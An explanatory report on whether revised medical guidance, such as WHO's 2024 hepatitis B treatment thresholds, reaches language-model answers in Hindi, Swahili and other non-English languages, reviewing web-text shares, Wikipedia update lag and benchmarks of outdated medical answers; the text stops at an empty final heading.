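# Whether revised medical and scientific consensus reaches AI answers in languages other than English

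## What it means for an answer to lag behind the evidence

Medical advice changes as evidence builds up. A health authority may recommend one treatment threshold for years and then replace it, and textbooks, websites and doctors adopt the new one at different speeds. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many of the questions that people used to take to those sources. They learn from a very large body of text, much of it older than the latest advice and a disproportionate share of it in English. A model might therefore give the new advice when asked in English and the old advice when asked in Swahili or Hindi.

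How often this happens is mostly unknown. Researchers have documented outdated medical answers well, but almost entirely in English. They have also found, for other kinds of facts, that a model that answers a question correctly in one language often gets it wrong in another. Hardly anyone has measured whether answers about revised advice differ between languages, so the case for such a gap rests largely on inference. Most of the evidence on outdated answers is medical, because medical guideline bodies publish dated versions of their conclusions. Few other sciences do, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply to them.

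### The hepatitis B revision of 2024

Hepatitis B is a viral infection of the liver. Chronic infection can scar the liver over many years and lead to cirrhosis (extensive late-stage scarring) or liver cancer. According to the World Health Organization's policy brief *Guidelines for the prevention, diagnosis, care and treatment* (2024), 253 million people had a chronic infection in 2022, 63% of them in Africa and the Western Pacific. Only 13% had been diagnosed and 3% had received treatment. Many of the people with the most at stake would ask about the disease in a language other than English.

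Antiviral drugs slow the disease, and the main question for a health service is who should get them. In 2015 WHO's *Guidelines for the prevention, care and treatment* gave priority to people with the most advanced liver disease and the greatest risk of death. The revision, which WHO (2024) announced on 29 March 2024, made many more people eligible for treatment.

| Criterion | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
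| Age | Adults | Adults, and adolescents from 12 years |
| Scarring of the liver | Cirrhosis | Significant fibrosis or cirrhosis |
| Virus in the blood, together with raised ALT | Above 20,000 IU/mL | Above 2,000 IU/mL |
| No access to a test for the amount of virus | Persistently raised ALT alone | Unchanged |

Fibrosis is scar tissue at any stage, and "significant" fibrosis is much less severe than cirrhosis. Clinicians estimate it from a blood score called APRI (the 2024 threshold is above 0.5) or from a scan of the liver's stiffness (above 7 kilopascals). ALT is a liver enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged. WHO puts the upper limit of normal at 30 units per litre for men and boys and 19 for women and girls. The 2024 advice also recommends treatment, whatever the test results, for people with HIV, hepatitis C or hepatitis D, a family history of liver cancer or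 cirrhosis, a suppressed immune system, diabetes, or one of a few other conditions. Meeting any one criterion is enough. WHO estimates that the new criteria cover at least half of all people with hepatitis B, up from 8 to 15% before.

*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case of a 36-year-old man with chronic hepatitis B, a virus level of 3,000 IU/mL and raised ALT. If he has no cirrhosis, he is eligible for treatment under the 2024 threshold but not under the 2015 one. After the revision, "Treat him" is the current answer and "Do not treat him yet" is the superseded answer.

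### Who sets the consensus, and how often it moves

Guideline bodies such as WHO, national health ministries and specialist societies turn research into recommendations. They rely on systematic reviews, which use a fixed search to gather all the research on a stated question, judge its quality and combine the results. For the hepatitis B revision, WHO drew on fifteen systematic reviews, two modelling analyses and four surveys of patients, health workers and programme managers. Its panel met in May 2023, ten months before publication.

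The panel used GRADE, a standard method that rates the certainty of the evidence from high to very low and then labels each recommendation strong or conditional. In choosing the label, the panel also weighs harms, costs, patients' preferences and what poorer health systems can manage. For adults with raised ALT, WHO strongly recommends treatment at any virus level above 2,000 IU/mL. It rated the evidence as high-certainty above 20,000 IU/mL but low-certainty between 2,000 and 20,000, the range that the revision added. A consensus revision is a dated change in what a recognised body or systematic review concludes on a stated question. It can reflect a shift in the balance of these considerations, so it does not necessarily show that the old answer was wrong when experts gave it.

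Estimates of how often conclusions change depend a good deal on who counts and how. The best-studied case is Cochrane, an international organisation that produces and updates systematic reviews. Its handbook instructs authors to assess every review periodically, since new studies can substantively change the findings. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) cites earlier research for an estimate that the conclusions of 20 to 30% of Cochrane reviews change over time. Direct counts over shorter periods are lower. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) followed the reviews in Cochrane's 1998 database for four years and found that conclusions had changed in 23 (9%) of the 254 that were updated. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined 204 updated reviews from 2010 that had pooled data on their main outcome,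 and reports changed conclusions in only 8.

The estimates disagree partly because they use different denominators. Many updates are repeat searches that find no new studies. French and colleagues found 23 changes, all among the 137 reviews that gained new studies, a rate of 17% for those reviews. Vladika and colleagues instead counted by question, over more than two decades. The verdict changed for 512 (33%) of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. Those questions went through 2,844 updates in all, so the rate per update was at least 18%. The "20 to 30%" figure is plausible over the life of a review but too high for a single update.

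Most medical answers are stable from year to year, so a model can score well on a general medical exam while lagging on nearly every answer that has changed. Full reversals are also rarer than the total number of changes suggests. In the data from Vladika and colleagues, the most common change is from "not enough information" to a definite finding.

### How an old answer ends up in a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. If the training text often puts the hepatitis B threshold at 20,000 IU/mL, the model becomes more likely to produce that number when someone asks. Each occurrence of a claim in the training text is one exposure. The weights hold no dated list of facts,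 and new guidance does not delete the old. Developers can add facts later by further training. They can also try to change a chosen fact through knowledge editing, a small, targeted adjustment, usually to the weights.

Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Vladika and colleagues give a cutoff of October 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and December 2023 for Meta's Llama 3.3, both released in 2024. Neither could have learned the March 2024 revision from its initial training. A later cutoff makes the current answer possible but doesn't guarantee it. The great majority of the revised verdicts that Vladika and colleagues tested dated from before 2023, and the models still often gave the older verdicts.

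The cutoff limits only closed-book answers, which a model gives from what it learned in training. Many chatbots can also use retrieval, in which software finds documents on the web or in a chosen collection and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval can make a large difference. In Siepmann and colleagues' hepatitis B experiment, GPT-4's agreement with the 2024 guideline rose from 51% to 91% once the model had the document.

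Hindi and Swahili have many millions of speakers but are low-resource languages, meaning that they make up little of the text in training data. The 2,000 threshold may appear hundreds of times in a model's English training data but never in the Swahili. A correct closed-book answer in Swahili then depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses a fact in one language that it learned from text in another.

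### Measuring the delay

Lag is the time between a revision and the point at which a model usually gives the current answer in a given language. Excess lag is the lag in one language minus the lag in English, for the same model and the same revisions:

*excess lag in Hindi = lag in Hindi − lag in English*

Suppose a company's models start usually giving the 2024 hepatitis B threshold in English in September 2025 and in Hindi in September 2026 (these dates are invented). The lag is about 17 months in English and 29 in Hindi, and the difference, 12 months, is the excess lag. Choosing a different date for the change in consensus would shift both lags equally, so a dispute over that date would not affect the excess lag.

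The lag begins at the first official publication, in any language. According to WHO's *New Hepatitis B treatment guidelines released in China* (2015), the Chinese edition of the earlier hepatitis B guideline came out on 15 May 2015, about two months after the English one. If chatbots had existed then, those two months would have counted towards the lag in Chinese, even though no model caused the delay.

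A trained model does not change until its developer updates it, so a tester observes lag by asking successive versions the same question. If there are many revisions to the consensus, of different ages, the tester can use a single version and find how old a revision has to be before the model usually gives the current answer. Both methods take a lot of data, and most researchers report a simpler measure, the stale-answer rate, which is the share of questions on revised matters to which a model gives the superseded answer.

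The stale-answer rate should be compared with the rate expected from guessing. Vladika and colleagues found stale-answer rates of 32 to 41% across eight models, all in English. Their questions allowed three verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information), so a model guessing at random would choose the superseded one a third of the time. Guessing alone could explain the lowest of these rates, though the models often cited old reviews in their explanations, which suggests outdated knowledge.

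### Errors and differences that resemble lag

A model that recommends lamivudine alone as the first drug for hepatitis B is wrong under both versions of the guideline, since WHO advised against it in 2015, because the virus easily becomes resistant, and kept that advice in 2024. The recommendation may reflect practice from before 2015, but the 2024 revision cannot explain it. It is a general error, and such errors are probably more common in languages with little training text. To account for them, a tester adds control questions on similar matters where the answer has not changed. One example is "Which drug should an adult normally start with?", since WHO preferred tenofovir and entecavir in both years. If a model fails on that question in Hindi as often as on the treatment threshold, which did change, it is weak on hepatitis B in Hindi generally, and its failures are not a sign of lag.

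Mistranslation is harder to catch, because it can reproduce the superseded answer exactly. The 2024 advice depends on the difference between fibrosis and cirrhosis. If a model has learned the new criterion but uses the word for cirrhosis when it answers in Swahili, it gives the 2015 criterion, and a grader would mark the answer as stale. The same error in the tester's translation of the question would distort the result just as much. Doubtful terms can at least be checked against WHO's English edition, which WHO's licence asks outside translators to identify as the binding one.

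Sometimes the answer differs between languages because the right answer differs between countries. China's 2022 national guideline recommends treatment for people with raised liver enzymes and any detectable virus, a lower threshold than WHO set in 2024. Treating a patient with raised ALT, a virus level of 500 IU/mL and no other risk factor or scarring would therefore be correct in China but go beyond WHO's advice. Where a health ministry still uses the 20,000 IU/mL threshold, a model that repeats it gives an answer that is locally correct but that WHO has superseded. Whoever designs a test has to decide which country's guidance counts as correct.

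Experts still disagree on some questions. WHO notes that some guidelines set the upper limit of normal ALT, a liver enzyme, at 22 units per litre for girls, while its own limit is 19. A 15-year-old girl with a virus level of 3,000 IU/mL and two ALT readings of 21, some months apart, qualifies for treatment under WHO's limit, but her ALT is normal under the other. Neither figure replaced the other, so a model that uses 22 is taking one side of a current disagreement. Official texts can also be inconsistent. The same WHO brief has a new recommendation on preventive treatment for all pregnant women with hepatitis B in places without the relevant laboratory tests, which it describes as conditional on one page and strong on another. A test question about how firmly WHO recommends the treatment would therefore have no clear correct answer.

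## How much text carries the old and the new advice in each language

WHO's 2015 advice on hepatitis B stood for nine years. During that time websites, textbooks and news articles could repeat its 20,000 IU/mL threshold, and many of those copies will have stayed online after the 2024 revision. If pages stating whichever threshold is current appear at a constant rate, and nobody corrects or deletes the old ones, then two years after the revision 108 months' worth of pages give the old number and 24 months' worth give the new one. The new threshold has 18% of the mentions at that point and doesn't reach half until 2033.

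Real pages are less orderly, since publishers correct some of them and a revision can bring a burst of news. But a count in real training text supports the same conclusion. OLMo 2 is a fully open model, so anyone can search the text behind it. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the corpus of about three trillion tokens that they give as OLMo 2's training data, for the title of every Cochrane review in their collection. Both the mean and median number of mentions per title fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They attribute this to older reviews having had more time to spread across the web.

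The count is weaker evidence about superseded answers than it may seem, because a title doesn't include the review's conclusion and Cochrane usually keeps the title when it updates a review. A mention of its review of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections could refer to the 2011 version, which called for better studies, or the 2019 version, which found a possible small benefit. The titles are also in English, so the count gives no information about Hindi or Swahili.

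Developers often remove near-duplicate documents from web text before training, and this may remove corrections. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of web text in more than 1,000 languages other than English, drawn from the web archive Common Crawl. The processing software groups highly similar documents in each language and keeps one from each group. If a clinic changes only the threshold on its page, from "20,000" to "2,000", the two versions would probably land in the same group, and the software could keep the old one. The crawls also run from the summer of 2013 to April 2024, so they cover all nine years of the 2015 advice but only about one month of its successor.

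### Too little text, or text that is too old

None of this puts other languages at a disadvantage to English, because the old threshold has the same head start in English. A language can be worse off than English in two ways, with different effects.

Suppose the English training text has 10,000 mentions of the old threshold and 2,000 of the new one. A language with a thousandth as much text, in the same proportion, would have 10 and 2. The new threshold would still have a sixth of the mentions, but 12 in total may be too few for the model to learn either threshold, in which case it would have to guess or rely on what it learned in English. If another language also has 12 mentions, but all from before the revision, its text supports only the old threshold, and more text from that period would make the model more likely to give the old answer.

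Only a lack of recent text directly favours the old answer. A shortage of text overall could do so indirectly, if a model must see a fact some minimum number of times to learn it. If that minimum were 50, a model would learn the old advice but not the new in a language with 100 mentions of the old and 20 of the new, even though the proportion is the same as in English. The languages most at risk would then be those with a middling amount of text, and in those with the least the model would learn neither answer.

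### Web text by language

Every other language has much less text on the web than English. W3Techs (2026), which surveys website technology, found in June 2026 that English was used on 49.7% of the sites whose language it knew, and Spanish, the next most common, on 6.1%. Those figures count every site equally, whatever its size. Penedo and colleagues put English at about 40% of the documents they extracted from Common Crawl.

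The rest is spread very unevenly across languages. The table below compares each language's number of documents in FineWeb2 with its number of first- and second-language speakers, as listed in *Equal opportunities in the access to quality online health information* (Couto and Lopes, 2021).

| Language | Documents (millions) | Speakers (millions) | Documents per 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 496.0 | 135 | 367 |
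| Russian | 699.1 | 258 | 271 |
| French | 360.1 | 267 | 135 |
| Indonesian | 100.2 | 199 | 50 |
| Bengali | 15.2 | 268 | 6 |
| Hindi | 22.1 | 600 | 4 |
| Urdu | 4.8 | 230 | 2 |

Swahili has 1.2 million documents, about an eighteenth of the Hindi total. Some of the shortage arises because the language is hard to recognise automatically. In tests on small models, Penedo and colleagues got the best results for Swahili by discarding almost 65% of the pages their software had labelled Swahili. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, as Swahili, Zulu and Tamil do. Tamil has more speakers than Italian (86.7 million to 66.8 million), but FineWeb2 has 43 times as many documents in Italian.

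For most smaller written languages, the web has very little medical text, old or new. FineWeb2 contains 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible sites or, less often, Wikipedia.

A developer's training data can differ widely from these shares. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists 84 billion tokens of Hindi and 100 billion of Russian, although FineWeb2 has 32 times as many documents in Russian as in Hindi. The team compiled the Hindi text from existing public collections. This eases the shortage but may do little to make the text more recent, since one of the collections is FineWeb2 itself, which ends a month after the hepatitis B revision.

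FineWeb2's published table gives a total for each language with no breakdown by year, so it can't show whether Hindi or Swahili text is older than English text. Text in a language may be newer on average than English text if people have only recently begun to publish much in it online, or older if health sites go years without an update. Crawlers also miss sites. To improve its coverage, Common Crawl has added more than 4,700 starting addresses in languages other than English since October 2024, all suggested by volunteers. These should bring in some recent pages that earlier crawls missed, though they are a tiny number compared with the size of the web.

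### Translated guidelines and health summaries

An official translation is the surest way for a new recommendation to enter a language. The two-month wait for WHO's Chinese edition in 2015 is a poor guide to the delay in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, which, unlike Chinese, are not among WHO's six official languages. Where doctors train and work in English, a health ministry may have little reason to translate a clinical guideline. Without a translation, the new advice has to reach patients' languages through news, leaflets and encyclopedias.

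CLEAR Global's *When health information speaks your language* describes a project in which physicians write short summaries of health topics in English and volunteers translate them into nine languages, including Swahili and Vietnamese. An earlier collaboration, which began in 2012, added or greatly improved more than 1,400 medical articles in local-language Wikipedias, according to Translators without Borders. In one year it produced 770 summaries but only 18 full-length articles. A short summary of hepatitis B may well leave out the treatment threshold. If it does include the threshold, the translation keeps the advice from the day the volunteer made it, even if the English text changes, until somebody translates it again.

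There is some evidence that translations carry over faults from the original. In *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) looked for citations of websites that English Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted or deprecated. Other editions still cited many of these sites, often in the same articles as the English edition. Of the articles that cited such a site, 73% in Uzbek and 58% in Hebrew had begun as translations, compared with less than 5% in large editions such as Russian and German. The study used an early 2023 snapshot without editing histories, so it can't show how often later corrections in English reach the translated versions.

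### How soon Wikipedia editions catch up

Volunteers maintain each language edition of Wikipedia separately, so when a fact changes, an editor normally has to update each one. San Francisco elected London Breed as mayor in June 2018. *Architecture for a Multilingual Wikipedia* (Vrandečić, 2020) reports that in March 2019, 165 of the 292 editions had an article on the city, and 86 of those named a mayor. Only 24 named Breed, and the other 62 named a predecessor. The English edition had changed the minute Breed took office. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, still named Dianne Feinstein, who left the post in 1988.

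Every wrong entry named a former mayor of San Francisco. Sixty-two editions gave a former mayor and 24 gave the current one, an imbalance that by itself favours the old answer. Eight of the 24 took the name from Wikidata, a shared database that automatically updates every page linked to it. Of the other 78 editions, 16 were current, or about a fifth. A shortage of editors probably explains most of the delay. English had more than 31,000 active contributors at the time of the paper, while over half of all editions had fewer than ten. Still, this is a single fact about an American city, and editors elsewhere may watch medical advice more closely than San Francisco politics.

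Newer work covers more facts but doesn't separate outdated facts from other mismatches as clearly. In *InfoSync*, Khincha, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared infoboxes, the summary tables beside Wikipedia articles, in 14 languages including Hindi. The topics included diseases and medicines. They used their method to propose edits for 603 pairs of tables, and Wikipedia's editors accepted 77% of the edits, so many of the mismatches between editions were real and worth fixing. But some edits added missing rows and others replaced old values, so the 77% doesn't measure how many facts were outdated.

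Comparisons of health articles have a similar limitation, because a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the text is outdated. Couto and Lopes started from 1,000 of the most viewed medical articles in English and scored the versions in 18 other languages. English scored best overall, and Urdu, Greek, Indonesian and Hindi scored worst. The seven measures included currency, completeness and authority, so a low overall score could mean a short article, an outdated one or both. Wikimedia UK's *The 6-week Wikipedia translation sprint* puts the Urdu article on pneumonia at 125 words with one reference, compared with about 7,600 words and 172 references in English. An article that short has hardly any room for a treatment recommendation, old or new. *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (2025) found that, among the German, Italian, Turkish and Chinese editions, the Chinese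 health pages share the fewest facts with their English counterparts. Old content could explain this, as could China's separate national guidelines.

The data show that text is scarce in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. They also show a skew towards old facts in dozens of Wikipedia editions, but only for a question about a mayor. To find out whether health text in Hindi or Swahili is also skewed, researchers would need to count the pages that give the old and the new answers to particular medical questions, and record their dates.

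There is reason to expect the smaller Wikipedia editions to lean toward older advice, because they draw on much the same research as the English one. Taylor, Proven and Areia (2025), in *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias*, found that 71 to 75% of the publications cited in the Vietnamese, Persian and Arabic editions in August 2022 also appeared in the English edition. The sample did not include Hindi or Swahili. If editors of the smaller editions mostly follow English articles, their pages will be only as current as the English versions they last worked from.

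A small Wikipedia edition can also benefit from covering a subject late. In *Tracking Knowledge Propagation Across Wikipedia Languages*, Valentim, Comarela and colleagues (2021) traced when each of 309 editions first gained a page on a subject, up to early 2020, and found that larger editions tended to have one first. They did not track corrections to existing pages. Someone who writes the first Bengali article on a treatment years after the English one may well start from the current English text. The Bengali edition would then carry the new recommendation and have no earlier article giving the old one.

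## How often models give outdated medical answers in English

In closed-book tests in English, models have given the outdated answer to 8% to 41% of questions on revised advice. Much of that range comes from differences in test design. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, has one of the highest rates in one test (39%) and the lowest in another (8%). The English baseline for measuring excess lag in another language therefore has to come from the same test, with the same format and scoring.

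### Cochrane verdicts that changed

Vladika and colleagues took their questions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information). The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. A subset called MedChangeQA contains the 512 questions whose verdict changed. A physician and a researcher with a background in biomedical engineering checked all 512 verdicts.

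Eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, answered without access to outside sources. DeepSeek-V3 gave the superseded verdict most often (40.6%), followed by GPT-4o (39.4%) and Mistral 24B (38.7%). OLMo 2 (32.0%) and Llama 3.3 (32.2%) gave it least often. Qwen 2.5 and two models with extra training on biomedical papers fell between 35 and 38%.

Some of these matches are accidental, since a model that guesses at random among three verdicts would give the superseded one a third of the time. A cautious model can also look more outdated than it is, because the superseded verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions. A model that always gave this answer would have a stale-answer rate of 46%, higher than any of the eight models, even if it had learned no old reviews. One that always answered "refuted" would have a rate of 24%.

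Average recall, reported in the same results, avoids this problem. Recall is the share of questions with a given verdict that a model gets right, and Vladika and colleagues average it over the three verdicts. A model that ignores the question and always gives the same verdict would score 33.3%. All eight models score above that against the superseded verdicts (35.3 to 39.8%), and they score 30.8 to 39.3% against the current ones. All but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 score higher against the old verdicts than the new. GPT-4o, for example, scores 38.9% against the old and 34.5% against the new. With 512 questions, chance alone can easily move this average by two points. The group's lean toward old verdicts is probably real but small, and some individual models may not have it.

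The full set of 16,501 questions serves as a rough control, since most come from reviews that Cochrane never updated. Average recall on the full set was 38 to 46%, so models do poorly on Cochrane verdicts in general. Every model scored 3 to 12 points lower on the current verdicts of the changed questions. This drop is the best sign in these data that revisions reduce models' accuracy.

Many of the reviews that models cited in their explanations were a decade old, which gives some support to the idea that stale answers come from old sources, but the evidence varies by model. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Cochrane in 901 of its 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o did so in two and usually referred only to "studies". GPT-4o had one of the highest stale-answer rates, but hardly any of its stale answers can be traced to an old source.

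### Successive versions of a guideline

An outdated answer is easier to recognise when it is one of several specific options. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test called TempoMed-Bench from guidelines in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They linked each guideline to earlier ones by the same organisation on the same topic. Language models then picked out recommendations that had changed, checked them, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each of 721 changes. Each question offers the current advice, the older guideline's advice, two answers that are wrong under both guidelines, and "I do not know".

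One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and fat in her liver. She is not obese under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she is obese under the 2024 guideline, which also considers waist size and related illness. The question names the society and the year 2024.

The table gives results for six of the 14 models. The last column covers only the cases in which a model chose wrong advice. If it chose at random among the three wrong options, the figure would be 33%.

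| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Other wrong advice | "I do not know" or unusable | Superseded advice as share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 45.8% | 82% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% | 23.0% | 15.0% | 4.5% | 61% |
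| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.8% | 64% |

Random errors would not produce this pattern, so it is stronger evidence than anything in MedChangeQA that models tend to choose old advice. It doesn't prove that the models learned the old guidelines, because advice that was once official is likely to look more sensible than an alternative made up for a test. For example, one made-up option in a question about radiotherapy safety checklists is to let software fill in every item and to remove human checks.

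GPT-4o's stale-answer rate is low because it answered "I do not know" 37% of the time, and another 9% of its responses were unusable. When it did choose advice, the advice was superseded in 14% of cases, compared with 17% for GPT-5. MedChangeQA has no "I do not know" option ("not enough information" is a verdict on the research), so a model that would otherwise give that answer has to pick a verdict, and sometimes picks the old one.

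Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the old advice correct. Accuracy fell to between 25 and 54% of its previous level. They then asked models to agree or disagree with the old and new statements for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at about the right date in only 4% of cases. Models seem to have learned much of the current advice but not when it became current.

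*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on written replies, as chatbot users would get, rather than on choices from a list. Tan and colleagues stopped simulated conversations where a clinician should apply a particular recommendation and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5's reply followed the recommendation in 63% of 32,155 conversations and GPT-4o's in 42%. The recommendations come from guidelines in English, German and Chinese. Tan and colleagues did not single out recommendations that had changed, so the figures reflect a general failure to apply guidance, only part of which is due to models lagging behind revisions.

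### Why accuracy falls gradually for newer guidelines

In TempoMed-Bench, models' accuracy is highest on changes in older guidelines and declines roughly linearly for newer ones, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. This gradual decline suggests that the cutoff is not the main cause of outdated answers, and that a model can still struggle with a revision published years before its cutoff.

Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text. If so, outdated answers should last longer in a language where few people repeat the new advice than they do in English. The count of Cochrane titles in OLMo 2's training text fits this explanation, but OLMo 2's answers fit it less well. The model had the lowest rate of outdated answers of the eight models in MedChangeQA, and its recall of old verdicts was only two points above guessing. With 13 billion weights, it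 may have been too small to learn many reviews of any age.

The TempoMed-Bench results could provide a better test. If models give old guidance because their training data contains more of it, their drop in accuracy on newer guidelines should come mainly from choosing the superseded option. If the newer questions are just harder, more of the drop should come from choosing the other wrong options or "I do not know". Guan and colleagues plot only accuracy by year, which can't separate these explanations. Researchers could also count mentions of both versions of each guideline in an open training corpus and check whether their relative frequency predicts a model's answer.

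The lack of a drop after the cutoff may be because models had already learned the evidence behind guidelines that did not yet exist. For example, in 2021 a group of Spanish cancer societies advised doctors to use "watch and wait" only in clinical trials and for a few selected patients. This approach means postponing surgery when a rectal tumour has disappeared after other treatment. Their 2025 guideline accepts it as an option because patients do about as well as with surgery, and the studies behind that change were published before the guideline. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed guidelines newer than the model, and some of the advice was already available in older papers. Other recommendations repeated an earlier edition of the guideline, a possibility that TempoMed-Bench rules out by using only advice that changed.

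The way the questions were written may also hide a drop. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, compared two kinds of question about mathematics and physics papers. On questions written by a language model, eight models did about 2 points better on average for papers from after their cutoffs. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts, six models did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. A language model also wrote the TempoMed-Bench questions. That benchmark has few questions for each year, about 38 if spread evenly from 2008 to 2026. At 70% accuracy, a score on 38 questions has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a moderate drop could easily go unnoticed.

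Models generally score lower on recent patient cases, but the size of the drop varies. In *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 solved up to 45% of case reports from before its cutoff and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those from after it. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the whole collection, but the largest drop was 4 points. Neither test focuses on revised advice, and a model may do better on an older case because that case was in its training text.

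*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) tests the effect of training cutoffs with 363 multiple-choice questions on treatment advice that changed between two versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 guideline, dated 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, whose training text runs past June 2023, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training text ends earlier, did much worse. The paper attributes the gap to newer training data rather than model size. But the models with early cutoffs are also older and weaker, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cutoff from that of general ability. Control questions on recommendations that hadn't changed would have helped.

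A jump for COVID-19 and a gradual decline for guidelines in general can both be right. COVID-19 treatments were covered so heavily that new advice about them probably gathered as many mentions in months as an ordinary guideline does in years. GPT-4o's training text ended only four months after the June 2023 version, but many of the changes had probably been in circulation for longer, because the two versions are numbers 5 and 11 and the society had updated the guideline several times in between.

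### Outdated advice that researchers made up

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, built a similar-looking test called DriftMedQA from invented advice rather than real superseded advice. They took 195 recommendations from diabetes and HIV guidelines current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory version of each, which they call "pseudo-outdated". For example, they might raise the blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes from 6.5% to 7.0%. The equivalent for hepatitis B would be a treatment threshold of 5,000 IU/mL, which WHO did not set in either 2015 or 2024.

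A language model wrote 11 patient scenarios for each version of each recommendation, 4,290 in all, and seven models had to endorse or reject the advice. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but also about 60% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and 72%, respectively. Ministral 8B rejected the most altered advice, 80%, but its average accuracy across current and altered advice was at most 60%, so it must have rejected roughly 60% or more of the current advice as well.

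GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B tend to agree with medical advice and Ministral 8B tends to reject it, but neither tendency is a lag in medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues renamed the test ConflictMedQA in the version they published in November 2025, and they called the altered advice "incorrect" instead of "outdated". The results are still a useful warning about yes-or-no questions. If a tester asks whether hepatitis B treatment starts at 20,000 IU/mL, a model that tends to agree will answer yes whether or not it learned the 2015 guideline. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, showed the same tendency in the TempoMed-Bench experiment with statements for each year. It agreed with both the old and the new statement in every year for 53% of the items.

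### Whether older questions are easier

Newer guidelines may divide patients into narrower groups and attach more conditions to each treatment, which could make questions about them harder even for a model with up-to-date knowledge.

MedRevQA partly supports this objection. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. But almost three quarters of the questions come from reviews that Cochrane never updated, so most had no earlier Cochrane verdict for the models to repeat. Superseded verdicts can therefore explain only a small part of the decline. Harder questions or fewer mentions of recent reviews could explain the rest. The models' training cutoffs all fall in 2023, so they can explain only the very end of the decline.

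Vladika and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing the old and new verdicts on the same question, for each of their 512 changed questions. TempoMed-Bench does so by offering the old and new advice as options in a single question. A model may guess when a question is hard, but guessing favours neither version. In both studies, however, the decline by year could still reflect differences in difficulty between questions. The COVID-19 study put the same questions to every model, so differences between models could reflect their ability but not the difficulty of the questions.

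### Models from 2026

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, August 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to assign a stage, which describes how far a cancer has spread, to 1,992 cases under current rules, and they got 65 to 67% right. Huang and colleagues did not separate outdated answers from other errors, so the test does not show how often the models gave outdated answers.

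Huang and colleagues also used MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark whose answer key for the most common type of lung cancer they consider largely outdated. When they trained a small model on current guidance, its score on lung-cancer cases with up-to-date answers rose from 45% to 58%, while its score on the outdated key fell from 33% to 23%. A better-informed model can therefore score lower on such a key. GPT-5.4 agreed with the outdated key 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini may still be giving the older advice, but the benchmark may also have been in their training text, or less of the key may be outdated than Huang and colleagues believe.

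There seem to be no closed-book results yet on revised advice for models released in the second half of 2026. The newest models in any of these studies are three versions of GPT-5.6. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested them only with evidence from the updated guideline supplied.

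## How far facts learned in English carry over during initial training

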